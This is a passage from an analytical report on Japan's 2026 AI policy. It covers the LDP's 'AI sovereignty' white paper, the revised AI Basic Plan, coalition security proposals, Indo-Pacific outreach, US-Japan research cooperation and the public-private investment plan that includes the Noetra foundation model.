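The metals had been scarce for most of a year by then, while Fable 5 had returned in less than three weeks. The metal shortage affected companies slowly because they could use up their stocks first, but new mines and refineries take years to build. Users lost Fable 5 overnight, but they could switch to a weaker model the same day, and the service did not have to be rebuilt once the order ended.

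The American cutoff did less measurable harm in Japan, partly because the banks had barely begun testing Mythos. A similar order would do more harm once banks relied on such a model every day to find and repair flaws. The National Security Secretariat listed all three rounds of Chinese export controls in its August paper on economic security but did not mention the suspension of Anthropic's models.

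## April to July 2026: the argument over AI sovereignty and the revised AI plan

While China was withholding metals from Japanese manufacturers, members of the Liberal Democratic Party were working out how much of its AI Japan should make itself. The party's AI subcommittee set out its conclusions in *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), whose English edition is dated May. It had heard from ministries, Japanese developers and foreign executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The paper is not binding, but the party's earlier white papers led to the AI law of 2025, and many ideas from this one reappeared in the government's plan in July.

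### From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty"

Politicians in many countries have called for "sovereign AI", which in its narrow sense means developing and owning a general-purpose foundation model at home. The party considers that insufficient and calls for "AI sovereignty", by which it means that Japan can control the AI it relies on, keep it running and bargain with suppliers, without depending excessively on any one country or company. It applies this to the whole stack, from chips to applications. It rejects what it calls "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism" and treats domestic production as one means among several.

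The argument starts from agentic AI, meaning systems that plan their own steps towards a goal, use other software and check the results without an instruction at each stage. The party thinks once such systems exist, countries will compete less on whose model scores best and more on how widely and safely they use AI. It also assumes no country can dominate every layer of the AI stack, so Japan can hold a strong position by supplying parts that others lack. On this view, making everything in Japan would be a poor use of money, even if it were possible.

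The party concedes that this reasoning has a weakness, because general-purpose models may eventually replace the specialised vertical AI it wants Japan to concentrate on. If they do, Japanese companies will need the best general models after all, and who owns them will matter a good deal. The party's only answer is that Japan should build and deploy its specialised products quickly.

The definition is also loose because the party sets no threshold for "excessive" dependence, so a minister could describe almost any mix of suppliers as sovereign. The slide edition of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) blurs the definition further with a heading that equates AI sovereignty with raising strategic indispensability in core fields. But a country can be indispensable in one product and still lose access to another, as the photoresist and hospital examples showed.

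### What the party would build and what it would buy

The party divides uses of AI by how much harm losing access would do. In defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, it wants Japan to secure autonomy, substitutes and resistance to disruption. For private and general use, it would have Japan use the world's best technology, wherever it comes from.

| Part of the stack | Make or control in Japan | Buy or share |
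| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | A common foundation model for robots and other physical AI | General-purpose models for ordinary business use |
| Data centres | Sites for government, critical infrastructure, sensitive data and real-time control | Sites abroad for other uses |
| Defence systems | Storage of sensitive data and control over who can access it | Connections to allies' software for some command systems |
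| Chips | Manufacturing equipment, wafers and materials in which Japan is strong | The rest of the supply chain, with like-minded countries |

The chip row relies on Japan's existing strengths. According to the party, Japanese companies have 78% of the world market for photoresist and 53% for silicon wafers. Japan's share of the market for chipmaking equipment as a whole is 28%, second to the United States but falling.

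The party also wants Japan to build products it does not yet have, including middleware, the software that collects and organises a company's data so that an AI model can use it. A few foreign companies dominate this market, and the party calls Japanese alternatives urgent. Without them, a factory could keep its data in Japan and still need a foreign product to make that data usable.

The strongest case for building AI at home is self-driving cars. Tesla in the United States, Wayve in Britain and several Chinese companies use "end-to-end" AI, in which one system learns to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. These systems improve as their cars collect more driving data, so a late entrant may fall further behind each year. Most Japanese developers still use separate modules and hand-written rules, and the party expects Japanese carmakers to start selling vehicles with Wayve's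 system in fiscal 2027. Buying from abroad gives carmakers the technology sooner but makes a domestic substitute harder to develop later.

In its paper, the party wants the economy ministry to produce, by 2027, a base for AI agents that matches the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several capability tests. This would mean building a frontier model in about a year and a half, even though the paper plays down the value of owning one. The party would justify the target by its purpose, since the work is part of a project on robots and physical AI.

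### A foreign model on a Japanese server

Suppose a ministry sorts benefit claims on its own server in Tokyo, using an open-weight model from a foreign developer. A strict advocate of sovereign AI would object because the model is not Japanese. The ministry does fairly well by the party's definition, because the claims never leave the country and the ministry holds its own copy of the model, like the hospital with downloaded weights.

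The remaining risks are largely the same whichever country the model comes from. Besides chips and power, the ministry needs engineers who understand the system and a second, already tested model in case the first proves flawed. It also needs to know how the model treats different kinds of claim. The party wants users to be able to compare what several models optimise for and which values they prioritise. Having the weights makes such testing easier but does not reveal what data the developer used, and testers can miss a fault that appears only in rare cases.

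If the ministry buys a Japanese model and runs it on an American company's cloud service, it has sovereign AI in the narrow sense, but the US government could order the cloud company to stop the service. The party's distinction is useful because it correctly separates this case, in which the ministry might be unable to sort claims the next day, from the case of the foreign model, in which it could continue.

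It works less well over several years, as the copy becomes outdated. If the foreign developer stops publishing weights, the ministry will need someone in Japan or a friendly country to train a replacement. Some ability to build models at home is therefore a form of insurance. The party allows for this by calling for domestic capability in essential areas, so sovereign AI and AI sovereignty are less opposed than the slogan suggests.

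The party wants to present Gennai, the government's AI tool, abroad as a working example of AI sovereignty because officials can choose among suppliers and models. That choice would give little protection against an order like the one of 12 June if all the options were American, like the banks' three suppliers.

### The governing parties' security proposals

The same question came up in the talks on the three security documents. On 8 June, Asia Today's *Japanese PM Sanae Takaichi moves to revise Japan security documents* (2026) listed AI among the central issues, along with defence spending and nuclear policy. The LDP and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party (Ishin), submitted separate proposals on 24 June, according to Jiji Press's *LDP, JIP Submit Proposals on National Security Paper Revision* (2026).

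Published accounts suggest that the LDP's proposal treated AI mainly as military equipment. An early draft emphasised interceptor drones, air defence and the ability to fight for a long time, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP drafts proposal to revise key security documents* (2026), which relayed a Kyodo News report. A personal blog post, *LDP Promotes Revision of Three Security Documents* (2026), lists AI with drones and unmanned vehicles among the capabilities the party wanted to develop. This evidence is thin, but it fits the white paper, in which the party had asked for the revised documents to reflect a shift to "AI and Data Centric Warfare". This meant giving one unit authority to combine the armed forces' data and changing procurement so that the military could update AI software continuously.

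The Liberal Democratic Party's General Council approved the proposal on 9 June. Grant Newsham, a retired US Marine colonel, told the newspaper Nikkei that he found it more urgent than the party's earlier ones. But he wanted Japan to address its shortage of soldiers by making military service a well-paid and respected career, rather than by turning to robots and AI.

Ishin went into more detail. In the Japan Innovation Party's *「危機の30年」時代の国家安全保障戦略* (2026), a proposal dated 17 June on security strategy for an age of crisis, the party argues that the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2026 marked the arrival of "algorithmic warfare". Sensors and AI find the enemy, intelligence staff identify the targets, and precision weapons with AI support destroy them, with the aim of paralysing the other side's decision-making. In this account, algorithms interpret the battle and humans approve. The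 party's recommendations follow from that:

- AI systems to support military command
- AI systems to track cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to influence what the public and its leaders believe
- large investments in AI and robotics, in preparation for weapons that act on their own
- Japanese leadership in writing early international guidelines on military AI

Ishin says little about what "humans approve" would require. If AI speeds up decisions as much as the party hopes, the person approving a strike may have only seconds to check it.

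The LDP and Ishin differ most clearly over foreign technology in state systems. Ishin wants a "domestic sovereign cloud" that could keep the government and critical infrastructure running in wartime, whatever a foreign government or company decided. All data would stay in Japan, only Japanese citizens with security clearance would operate the cloud, and the encryption and underlying technology would be Japanese. Taken literally, the requirement for Japanese technology would exclude the American-designed processors on which most advanced AI runs, and Ishin does not explain what would replace them. For drones, however, it would accept products from allies. The LDP would insist on Japanese control of the sensitive core of state systems and connect some of the rest to allies' software.

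The parties also use "indispensability" differently. For the LDP, it comes from products such as photoresist. Ishin wants Japan to become indispensable to the United States as an ally, through military contribution more than industry. Ishin's section on economic security is only a few lines long and refers readers to a separate paper on energy, so the coalition's economic case for AI came almost entirely from the LDP.

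### The AI Basic Plan of July 2026

The government replaced its first AI plan after about half a year, although it intends to revise the plan only about once a year. The English translation of the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) is dated 14 July. The government attributes the early revision to the rapid spread of agentic AI, which it says is beginning to run whole operations in industry, government, research and national security.

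The government concludes from this that the way a country puts agentic AI to work is "directly linked to national strength", including its economy, defence and technology. Its reasoning is that organisations that use agents can decide and act faster. This is plausible, but the government offers little evidence for it. It gives no estimate of the effect on defence, and its only estimate for the economy is a projection, cited in a footnote, that faster adoption will raise the growth of total factor productivity by 0.2 percentage points. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If the gain were annual and lasted ten years, output would be about 2% higher than otherwise, which is worth having but would hardly change Japan's place among the powers.

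| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's position | Behind even some smaller economies in investment, with the gap growing every year | Use growing quickly in large companies, but gaps in use and private investment wider by 2025 |
| Development priorities | Physical AI and AI for science | Vertical AI added to these two |
| Foreign suppliers | Autonomy, including the ability to operate AI independently | Open "AI sovereignty", with several models in use and like-minded countries as partners |
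| Gennai | More than 100,000 government employees, on the prime minister's instruction | 180,000 employees, with AI agents to be added |
| AI Safety Institute | Staff to double immediately, with Britain's institute of about 200 as the benchmark | More staff, but no number |

The largest change is that the government has adopted the LDP's idea of sovereignty. It now wants to avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company at each layer, and extends this aim to the whole supply chain "from minerals to software". It proposes running several models side by side as one way to do this. It names government, defence and critical infrastructure as the fields where Japan most needs to withstand a disruption.

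Besides giving people chatbots, the government will write rules for ministries that want to deploy AI agents, and it is making Gennai open-source so that local governments can run it themselves. A new team in the Cabinet Secretariat will coordinate a review of laws and guidelines that hinder AI. The government is also preparing to enforce a 2026 amendment to the privacy law. Under the amendment, organisations may pass on personal data without the person's consent if the recipient uses it only to develop AI or for other work that counts as compiling statistics. Recipients who break the conditions face penalties. The amendment could help with one of Japan's main problems in vertical AI, the scattering of useful data among many organisations, but it does not oblige anyone to share data.

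The government still wants to develop a domestic model for physical AI and a successor to Fugaku, build more data centres, and strengthen supply chains for robot parts such as motors and sensors. It also wants Japan to host a network of open-source and open-weight models with friendly countries. The funding amounts are part of the growth strategy that the government was preparing at the same time.

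The government often softened the LDP's requests. The party wanted to more than double the staff of the office that runs AI policy, while the government promised to strengthen the office. The party wanted an AI summit in Japan in fiscal 2028, while the government will hold one "at an early date". The vaguer commitments make the plan easier to carry out, but they also make it harder to check whether the government has met them.

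In mid-July, official ambitions still concerned particular activities, as they had in December, and neither the white paper nor the July plan set a target rank for Japan among AI powers. The party wrote that Japan could be among the world's leaders in using agentic AI, and aimed for the world's highest level of AI use in public administration. The government kept its slogan about the most AI-friendly country and added that Japan should become one of the leading centres for vertical AI.

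### Cyberattacks, generated content and the AI Safety Institute

The government's plan gives safety more space than might be expected in a plan to promote AI, and it gives cyberattacks the most attention. The government is concerned about AI agents that can, on their own, find a weakness in a system, plan and carry out an attack, and revise the method if it fails. The LDP had cited Mythos and an earlier spying campaign as evidence that this threat was no longer hypothetical. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had stopped the campaign, in which AI did most of the work.

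The government's response is Project YATA-Shield, a package led by the Cabinet Secretariat and involving twelve ministries and agencies. Officials will use frontier models to look for weaknesses in important government systems. They will also warn the operators of critical infrastructure and urge software companies to find and repair flaws early. The work will start in the financial sector, and other industries are to copy what succeeds there. The government also plans to cooperate further with foreign agencies and AI developers. It needs their help because the models best suited to this work are foreign.

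The aim of AI sovereignty is hardest to meet in cybersecurity. Government systems and critical infrastructure are among the fields that must withstand a cutoff, but the plan for defending them relies on models that a foreign government can withdraw, as the United States had done a month earlier. An older or open-weight model could take over some of the work, but an attacker with a newer model might find flaws that the older one misses. The government intends to develop Japanese technology for finding and correcting vulnerabilities but has not said when it should be ready.

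To counter false images, recordings and text, the government will fund technology that identifies AI-generated content, such as digital watermarks, which developers build into a model's output, and tools for checking material afterwards. Watermarks work only when the developer adds them and the user cannot remove them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can often avoid them, so the checking tools would have to catch the most determined offenders. The government does not require companies to label what their models produce.

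Much of the technical work falls to Japan's AI Safety Institute. Under the July plan, the institute is to:

- evaluate frontier models before they contribute to a national security incident, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks
- collect and share reports of vulnerabilities and accidents from abroad
- help to write safety guidelines, including for AI agents, and international standards
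- exchange methods with its American and British counterparts

Technology companies also want to hire the specialists these tasks require, so the LDP proposed high and flexible salaries, secondments from ministries and secure funding, again with the British institute as the benchmark. In July the government promised to recruit more technical experts but dropped the comparison with Britain and the pledge to double the staff. It did not report how many people the institute employed by then, so the plan does not show whether the December promise was kept.

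The AI law has no penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate, a problem that more staff would not solve. The LDP wanted the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that ignore requests for information in bad faith, because Japan could otherwise learn less in an emergency than the United States, Europe or China, whose governments have broader powers. The government agreed only to use its existing powers more quickly and to keep the law under review. If a foreign developer declined to provide a model for testing, the institute would have to rely on the developer's publications, its own partners abroad, or tests of the version available to any customer.

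## From May 2026: the AI role Japan seeks in the Indo-Pacific

On 2 May 2026, two months before the revised AI plan, Prime Minister Takaichi extended the argument about dependence to the rest of Asia. She told students in Hanoi that no country could easily secure all the computing power, data infrastructure and skilled people it needed for AI, so Japan wanted to work with Vietnam and other like-minded countries. The speech, *Foreign Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae*, updated the Free and Open Indo-Pacific (FOIP), which has guided Japan's policy in the region since Shinzo Abe presented it in Kenya in 2016.

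The new version has three priorities. Japan will help build economic infrastructure for "the age of AI and data", including more secure supplies of energy and critical materials. It will also seek growth through joint business projects and shared rules, and expand security cooperation. AI is prominent in the first priority, but Takaichi spent longer on oil because the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz was threatening supplies across Asia.

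She said the purpose was for countries in the region to have the freedom to decide for themselves. The Foreign Ministry's Japanese summary of the policy uses the word for autonomy here, the same word as in the "strategic autonomy" that Japan wants for itself.

The government has not defined regional leadership in AI. Judging by its projects, success would mean that other countries run AI on networks and in data centres Japan helped build, use models Japanese developers helped train, employ engineers who studied in Japan and follow rules Japan helped write.

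### Aid, security assistance and state finance

The government published a list of projects with the speech, available in English as the Embassy of Japan in Korea's *The Updated Free and Open Indo-Pacific*. The list gives no sums or completion dates for the AI projects, so it shows the breadth of Japan's work but not how much Japan is spending.

Development aid pays mainly for the lowest layers of the AI stack. Japan is supporting new undersea cables for Micronesia, Nauru and Kiribati with the United States and Australia. It is also helping to lay Tuvalu's first international cable, with New Zealand and Taiwan as well as the United States and Australia. Islanders need a good connection to make much use of AI services that run abroad.

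Takaichi grouped the cables with satellite links, optical networks and Open RAN under the name "FOIP Digital Corridor". Open RAN allows mobile networks to combine equipment from different manufacturers, and Japan is testing it in the Philippines and Indonesia. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strengthening Diplomatic Capabilities* (2026), a June briefing for the expert council, lists the corridor among the ways to make Japan indispensable. That aim can conflict with the autonomy Japan promises its partners, because a country that cannot replace a Japanese supplier depends on Japan. Open RAN reduces the conflict because a phone company can change one supplier without rebuilding its whole network.

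Japan's second instrument is Official Security Assistance, which gives equipment to the armed forces of friendly countries. Starting in 2023, the government approved 16 projects in 11 countries worth 15 billion yen, and it budgeted 18.1 billion yen (about $121 million) for fiscal 2026 alone. Recipients get patrol boats, coastal radar and drones, including unmanned aircraft for Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Tonga. The ministry named no AI system among the equipment and gave priority to monitoring the seas, so this money has done little for Japan's role in AI so far.

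The government is adding a scheme for companies, called the Overseas Economic-Security Arrangement, under the revised Economic Security Promotion Act. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation will invest in private projects abroad that matter for economic security. Its investments will be subordinated, so other investors will get their money back first if a project fails. This could make it easier for a Japanese company to attract private lenders for a data centre in a risky market.

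Japan already supports large data centres that Japanese companies are building and running in India. It has also started pilot projects in Bhutan for data centres that could supply computing power for AI. The best-documented recent use of state finance, however, is for oil. Japan and Vietnam agreed that Japan's state export insurer would help the Nghi Son refinery buy crude, as the first project of an Asian energy partnership. According to the minutes of the expert council's August meeting, a member put the partnership's size at about $10 billion.

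### Language models, training and shared rules

Takaichi's most distinctive offer is to work with Southeast Asian countries on AI models that reflect Asia's languages and cultures. She wanted these models to come from an initiative to create AI together, which Japan and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) announced in October 2025. The project list includes developing a local-language model with Cambodia.

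Large AI companies have less reason to work on a language like Khmer, which has far fewer speakers than English or Chinese and much less text online. A team in Phnom Penh would probably build on an existing model. It could collect good Khmer text and continue training an open-weight model on it, with Japan supplying computing power and engineers. If Cambodia kept the finished weights, it could go on using the model even if Japan later withdrew.

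Training people is slower, but its effects may last longer. Vietnam-Japan University, part of the institution where Takaichi spoke, opened a programme for chip engineers in 2025. Vietnam wants to train 500 semiconductor researchers to doctoral level by 2030 and expects Japan to host about half of them, according to The Star's *Japan’s Takaichi lays out revamped Indo-Pacific vision in speech during special visit* (2026). Japan is also offering advanced AI courses in Southeast Asia and Africa.

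Japan needs these students too. In August, a member of the expert council said that about half the doctoral science students at Japanese universities are foreign and that many of them are Chinese, especially in sensitive fields such as robotics. The member wanted Japan to recruit more widely and thought India and Southeast Asia were the most promising places to look.

Japan can build shared rules on the Hiroshima AI Process, but the resulting code of conduct is voluntary. Trade agreements are stronger because they bind their members. Takaichi wants to expand the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that includes Japan and Vietnam, and to start membership talks soon with the Philippines, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. She also wants stricter pact rules on electronic commerce and supply chains, and action against economic coercion. Such rules would affect how AI companies sell across borders,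 although she did not propose a chapter on AI itself.

### The case for a third supplier

*Japan Takes the Lead in Updated Indo-Pacific Initiative* explains that FOIP was meant from the start to give the region's countries more options, so that rivalry between the United States and China would not take away their room for manoeuvre. The title of *Japan's Pragmatic Risk-Hedging in an Age of Strategic Uncertainty* (2026), by Mie Oba of the Japan Institute of International Affairs, suggests a similar view of the update.

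On 8 June, a member of the expert council went further, arguing that Japan had a good opportunity to act as a "third pole" and show the world an option other than choosing between Washington and Beijing. According to the minutes of the June meeting, the member named a larger CPTPP, the digital infrastructure in the updated FOIP, and the Hiroshima process as sources of leverage. The member said Japan should use them to become more autonomous, especially from the United States in digital infrastructure.

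Four days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, which made it easier to see why a government that depends on a single foreign AI supplier is safer with a second one under a different government. In August a council member argued that Japan could become indispensable by helping developing countries gain control of their own digital systems. The same month, the Japanese government wrote that it wanted a major role in creating a trustworthy AI ecosystem centred on the Indo-Pacific.

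In June, another member described almost the opposite role, saying Japan should keep the European Union, India and ASEAN from drifting away from the United States and so broaden the base of the US alliance. Japan would find it hard to play both roles, because a country that wants less to do with Washington has little use for a supplier that is trying to keep it close. Official policy leans towards the alliance, since the government says it will carry out the updated FOIP with "its ally, the United States", and other like-minded partners. Japan's offer is better described as a choice of supplier than as neutrality.

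### What partner governments have agreed to

ASEAN's leaders have endorsed Japan's approach in general terms. In October 2025 they adopted a joint statement with Takaichi that confirmed the common ground between FOIP and ASEAN's own outlook on the Indo-Pacific. This shows goodwill, but it doesn't oblige ASEAN countries to buy Japanese AI.

India agreed to something more specific at a summit in early July 2026, where Takaichi and Prime Minister Narendra Modi decided to deepen cooperation on data centres and semiconductors and to hold regular talks on AI, within a framework that began in April. *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026), a Kyodo report in the South China Morning Post, attributes Japan's outreach to its aims of relying less on the leading American and Chinese companies and promoting Japanese ones abroad. The technology investor SoftBank and Sakana AI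 attended similar talks between Japan and France in June, where participants discussed working together in developing countries.

Japan's ambassador to Malaysia, Noriyuki Shikata, told the Malaysian news agency Bernama that the updated FOIP suited Malaysia's aim of becoming a leading regional centre for digital technology, as reported in Lim's *Japan’s Updated FOIP Complements Malaysia’s Digital Hub Aspirations* (2026). His remarks are better evidence of how Japan presents the policy than of what Malaysia wants from it. The same is true of a claim by Kazuto Suzuki, a member of the expert council, that many countries are planning economic security policies on the Japanese model.

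### The weaknesses of Japan's offer

Japan cannot protect its partners from losing access to American AI models if it depends on those models itself. Suppose a Japanese company opens a data centre in Bhutan and sells hospitals there an AI service built on an American model. The hospitals would then depend on both the Japanese company and the American model. If the US government stopped foreign access to the model, the hospitals would lose the service, and everyone in Japan would lose access too.

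When the expert council discussed this problem in August, one member cited the suspension of Anthropic's models and wanted Japan to obtain the same promises of continued service that foreign suppliers make to their home governments. Such promises would help in a commercial dispute, but less against an order like the one in June, because a company has to obey its own government even if that means breaking a promise to a foreign one.

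Chips raise the same difficulty. The government wants to supply ASEAN with digital infrastructure based on next-generation Japanese CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. But most advanced AI runs on American-designed processors of a different kind. A Japanese CPU could save electricity and do some of the work without making a data centre independent of the United States.

Members of the council disagreed about how far Japan could overcome these limits. In June, one said Japan's AI industry was far behind those of the United States and China because Japan had no comparable group of internet companies to build on, and that uncertain demand was holding it back. In August, a member called Japan one of the few other countries that could achieve digital sovereignty across the whole AI stack. Both could be right, since the second claim is about what Japan might do, but Southeast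 Asian governments must choose from what suppliers can deliver now.

Chinese open-weight models are an even harder problem for Japan. They already rival American ones among developers who build on open models, and many are free to download. A ministry in Jakarta that runs one on its own server is fairly well protected against a cutoff, as is the ministry in Tokyo that runs a foreign model. Japan's argument about dependence is therefore stronger against American online services than against Chinese open models.

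Japan would have to compete on other grounds, such as better results in local languages, engineers who can maintain the system, and tests that show how the model behaves. These advantages cost money each year, while the rival product is free. Japanese developers might also find that the best starting point for a Khmer model is a Chinese one. The result could still be useful to Cambodia, but it would be weak evidence that Japan offers an alternative to China.

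Partners can also deal with the two larger powers directly. India belongs to the Quad with Japan, the United States and Australia, so it doesn't need Japan as an intermediary in Washington. On 31 October 2026 the four foreign ministers announced more than $85 million to support access to reliable AI services in the Indo-Pacific, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026). Jiji reported no breakdown by country. The energy partnership is more than a hundred times as large, although much of that is likely to be loans to Asian buyers.

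### The Genesis Mission

Japan's largest published commitment to international AI cooperation in 2026 was to work with the United States on the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that uses AI and advanced computing to speed up scientific research. On 4 June the department announced Japan as the programme's first international partner, and the National Security Secretariat repeated this in its August paper.

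The United States and Japan each plan to spend $500 million over five years if their legislatures approve the money, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Eleven joint teams will work on quantum computing, fusion, biotechnology, materials, particle physics and laboratories where AI and robots run experiments. The teams will draw on twelve American national laboratories and twelve Japanese institutions, and have access to supercomputers in both countries, including Fugaku.

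Much of this builds on existing links. In January RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku, signed an agreement with Argonne National Laboratory, the computer maker Fujitsu and the American chip company Nvidia. The agreement covers AI for science, robots that automate experiments, and combining quantum computers with supercomputers (RIKEN, 2026). RIKEN's president, Makoto Gonokami, welcomed Japan's selection in *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership* (2026).

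The partnership could give the United States a practical reason to keep cooperating with Japan if American scientists came to rely on Japanese accelerators or automated laboratories. But the mission's stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, and other countries may join after Japan. The agreement concerns research, so it gives Japan no special right to supply American AI to the rest of Asia.

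Scientific partnership did not protect Japan's access to commercial models either. The US order to Anthropic came eight days after the Genesis announcement, and users in Japan, the mission's first partner country, lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. If Japan spends its $500 million evenly, it will pay about $100 million a year for the partnership, more than the four Quad members together pledged for AI access across the Indo-Pacific.

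## June and July 2026: the investment plan for models, robots, chips and computing

On 21 July 2026, a week after the date of the revised AI plan, the government published its investment plans as part of the Japan Growth Strategy. The government expects companies and the state to invest more than 370 trillion yen in Japan by fiscal 2040, across 17 strategic fields. The first field listed is AI and semiconductors. The total is about $2.3 trillion at 161.55 yen to the dollar, the June 2026 rate that Japan.co.jp used.

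### What the 370 trillion yen includes

The figure is a forecast and commits nobody to spending. Officials first wrote roadmaps for 62 products and technologies, including support for investment and ways to create demand. They then asked the main companies and industry groups how much they planned or expected to invest if the government carried out the roadmaps, and added up the answers, as the Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案） 参考資料* explains. Growth strategy minister Minoru Kiuchi said on 24 June that the government would refine the amounts during budget talks, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

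Companies would probably have made some of these investments without any new policy, so the total overstates what the strategy adds. But the total is also incomplete, because some products had no estimate running to 2040. The total averages about 25 trillion yen a year over 15 years.

The government has not said how much of this the state would pay. It assumed extra public spending of 10 trillion yen a year, but the business monthly FACTA called this a mechanical assumption in *金融市場を揺さぶる370兆円の成長戦略* (2026). According to the magazine, the government gave no actual figure because it feared that worries about public debt would push up long-term interest rates. If the state spent 10 trillion yen a year for 15 years, it would pay 150 trillion yen, or about 40% of the total.

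Prime Minister Takaichi wants public spending to attract private money. Reuters' *Japan to target $2.3 trillion public-private investment by 2040* (2026) reports that in June the government was considering multi-year budgets, so that companies could rely on support for longer. It might also issue bridging bonds, which cover a temporary need and have a guaranteed method of repayment. These bonds would let the heavily indebted government argue that it was still fiscally disciplined, as the New York Statesman's *Japan plans major AI, chip and space investment push* points out. The government relaxed long-standing fiscal limits when it approved the strategy in July, according to Li's *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy* (2026).

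By November Takaichi also wanted to raise money by selling more of the Bank of Japan's share funds and putting the gains into a new special account, a budget separate from the general one, according to 日本時事新聞's *成長戦略の実行計画案、重点16項目を提示 首相、日銀ETFの追加売却益を新特別会計の財源に* (2026). The government was also choosing priorities from the 62 products for an action plan due at the end of the year. 日本時事新聞 counted 16 priority items, including chips, physical AI and shipbuilding, while the title of *Japan Picks 28 Priority Items for 370-T.-Yen Investments* (2026) gives 28.

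Yu (2026) reports in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* that AI and chips account for 101.6 trillion yen, a little over a quarter of the total. Most of the rest is for fields that have little to do with Japan's rank in AI, such as shipbuilding, drugs and video games. The exceptions are data centres and cloud services, which the government lists under a separate digital field. Takaichi expected 80 trillion yen of investment in physical AI, but that figure includes semiconductors, so it is a poor guide to spending on models and robots alone.

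### The targets for 2030 to 2040

In the strategy, the government set targets for market size or market share:

| Product | Market now or forecast | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI robots | About 60 trillion yen worldwide in 2040 | More than 30% of the world market, or 20 trillion yen, in 2040 |
| Chips made in Japan | About 8 trillion yen a year now | 15 trillion yen in 2030 and 40 trillion in 2040 |
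| Vertical AI | About 3 trillion yen in Japan in 2030 | At least 5 trillion yen in sales worldwide in 2030 |
| Cloud services in Japan | About 4 trillion yen now, growing by more than 20% a year | 30 trillion yen by 2035 |
| Self-driving vehicles | Possibly larger than today's whole car market | About 25% of world sales in the 2030s |

The vertical AI target is very ambitious for a date four years away. Even if Japanese suppliers won the entire home market, they would have to sell 2 trillion yen's worth abroad to reach it.

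The chip and cloud targets cover business in Japan, whoever owns it. A foreign company's factory in Japan would count towards the chip target, and an American company's cloud sales to Japanese customers would count towards the cloud target. Japan could therefore reach the cloud target while becoming more dependent on American suppliers.

In an earlier draft of the robot roadmap, the Cabinet Secretariat wrote that Japan should become a "third pole" alongside the United States and China by winning its 30% share. The draft applied this idea only to AI robots, a field in which Japan already has large manufacturers. The July strategy has the same share and sales target but omits the phrase.

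### Noetra and the domestic foundation model

Noetra, a new company, runs the government's largest single project for an AI model. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda are its core members, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). The investors include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, Japan's three largest banks, and the AI developers Sakana AI and Preferred Networks. Engineers on loan from the members and partner organisations form the core of its research team. Stan (2026) reported in *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* that its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, left SoftBank to run it and called the company a last chance for Japan.

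On 30 June the economy ministry chose Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) to carry out the project, which it calls FRONTia. Noetra will build a multimodal foundation model, which handles images, video and sound as well as text. AIST will do exploratory research with 13 institutions, including Cambridge and Oxford, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

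The state may pay up to 1 trillion yen in total, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) gives a matching figure of about $6 billion. The ministry announced 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*.

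The later payments are not certain. The project runs for five years, but the first contract lasts only until March 2028, according to *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), the call for proposals from NEDO, the state agency that manages the project. Outside experts will review progress every year, and NEDO can cut the budget or stop the work. NEDO will own the intellectual property in the model so that no single company can monopolise it. Noetra is to release the trained weights to users in Japan before the project ends, according to NEDO's project summary.

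In the project's basic plan, which dates from March 2026, NEDO gave several reasons for paying for the model with public money:

- Private companies in Japan would struggle to buy enough chips on their own.
- Manufacturers need a model they can train on factory data without putting that data at risk.
- If Japan relies on foreign models, foreign developers may decide how much electricity its AI uses.
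- The market for general-purpose models could depend on whether foreign governments apply their export controls beyond their borders.

The last reason became much more persuasive three months later, when the United States used its export controls to cut off Anthropic's foreign users.

Noetra and NEDO have set the following schedule:

| Date | Planned step |
| --- | --- |
| By March 2027 | First release of a reasoning model with strong Japanese |
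| April 2027 | Construction starts on a computing site with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips |
| June 2028 | The site opens |
| By March 2029 | A model that handles text, images, video and sound |
| By March 2031 | A model that also understands space and the physical properties of objects |

Noetra will use computing power from providers based in Japan until the site in Sakai, near Osaka, opens. After that, it will have only about nine months to use the new chips for the model due in March 2029. Rubin was Nvidia's latest generation of chips when Noetra announced the plan, but Nvidia may have released a newer one by 2028.

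The basic plan sets no score that the model must reach. NEDO expects to use existing tests of knowledge and reasoning, and will review its choice of tests every year because the field has no settled test for multimodal models. This gives Noetra room to adapt but makes failure harder to identify. The Liberal Democratic Party had asked for something far more demanding, a base for AI agents that matched the world's top models by 2027.

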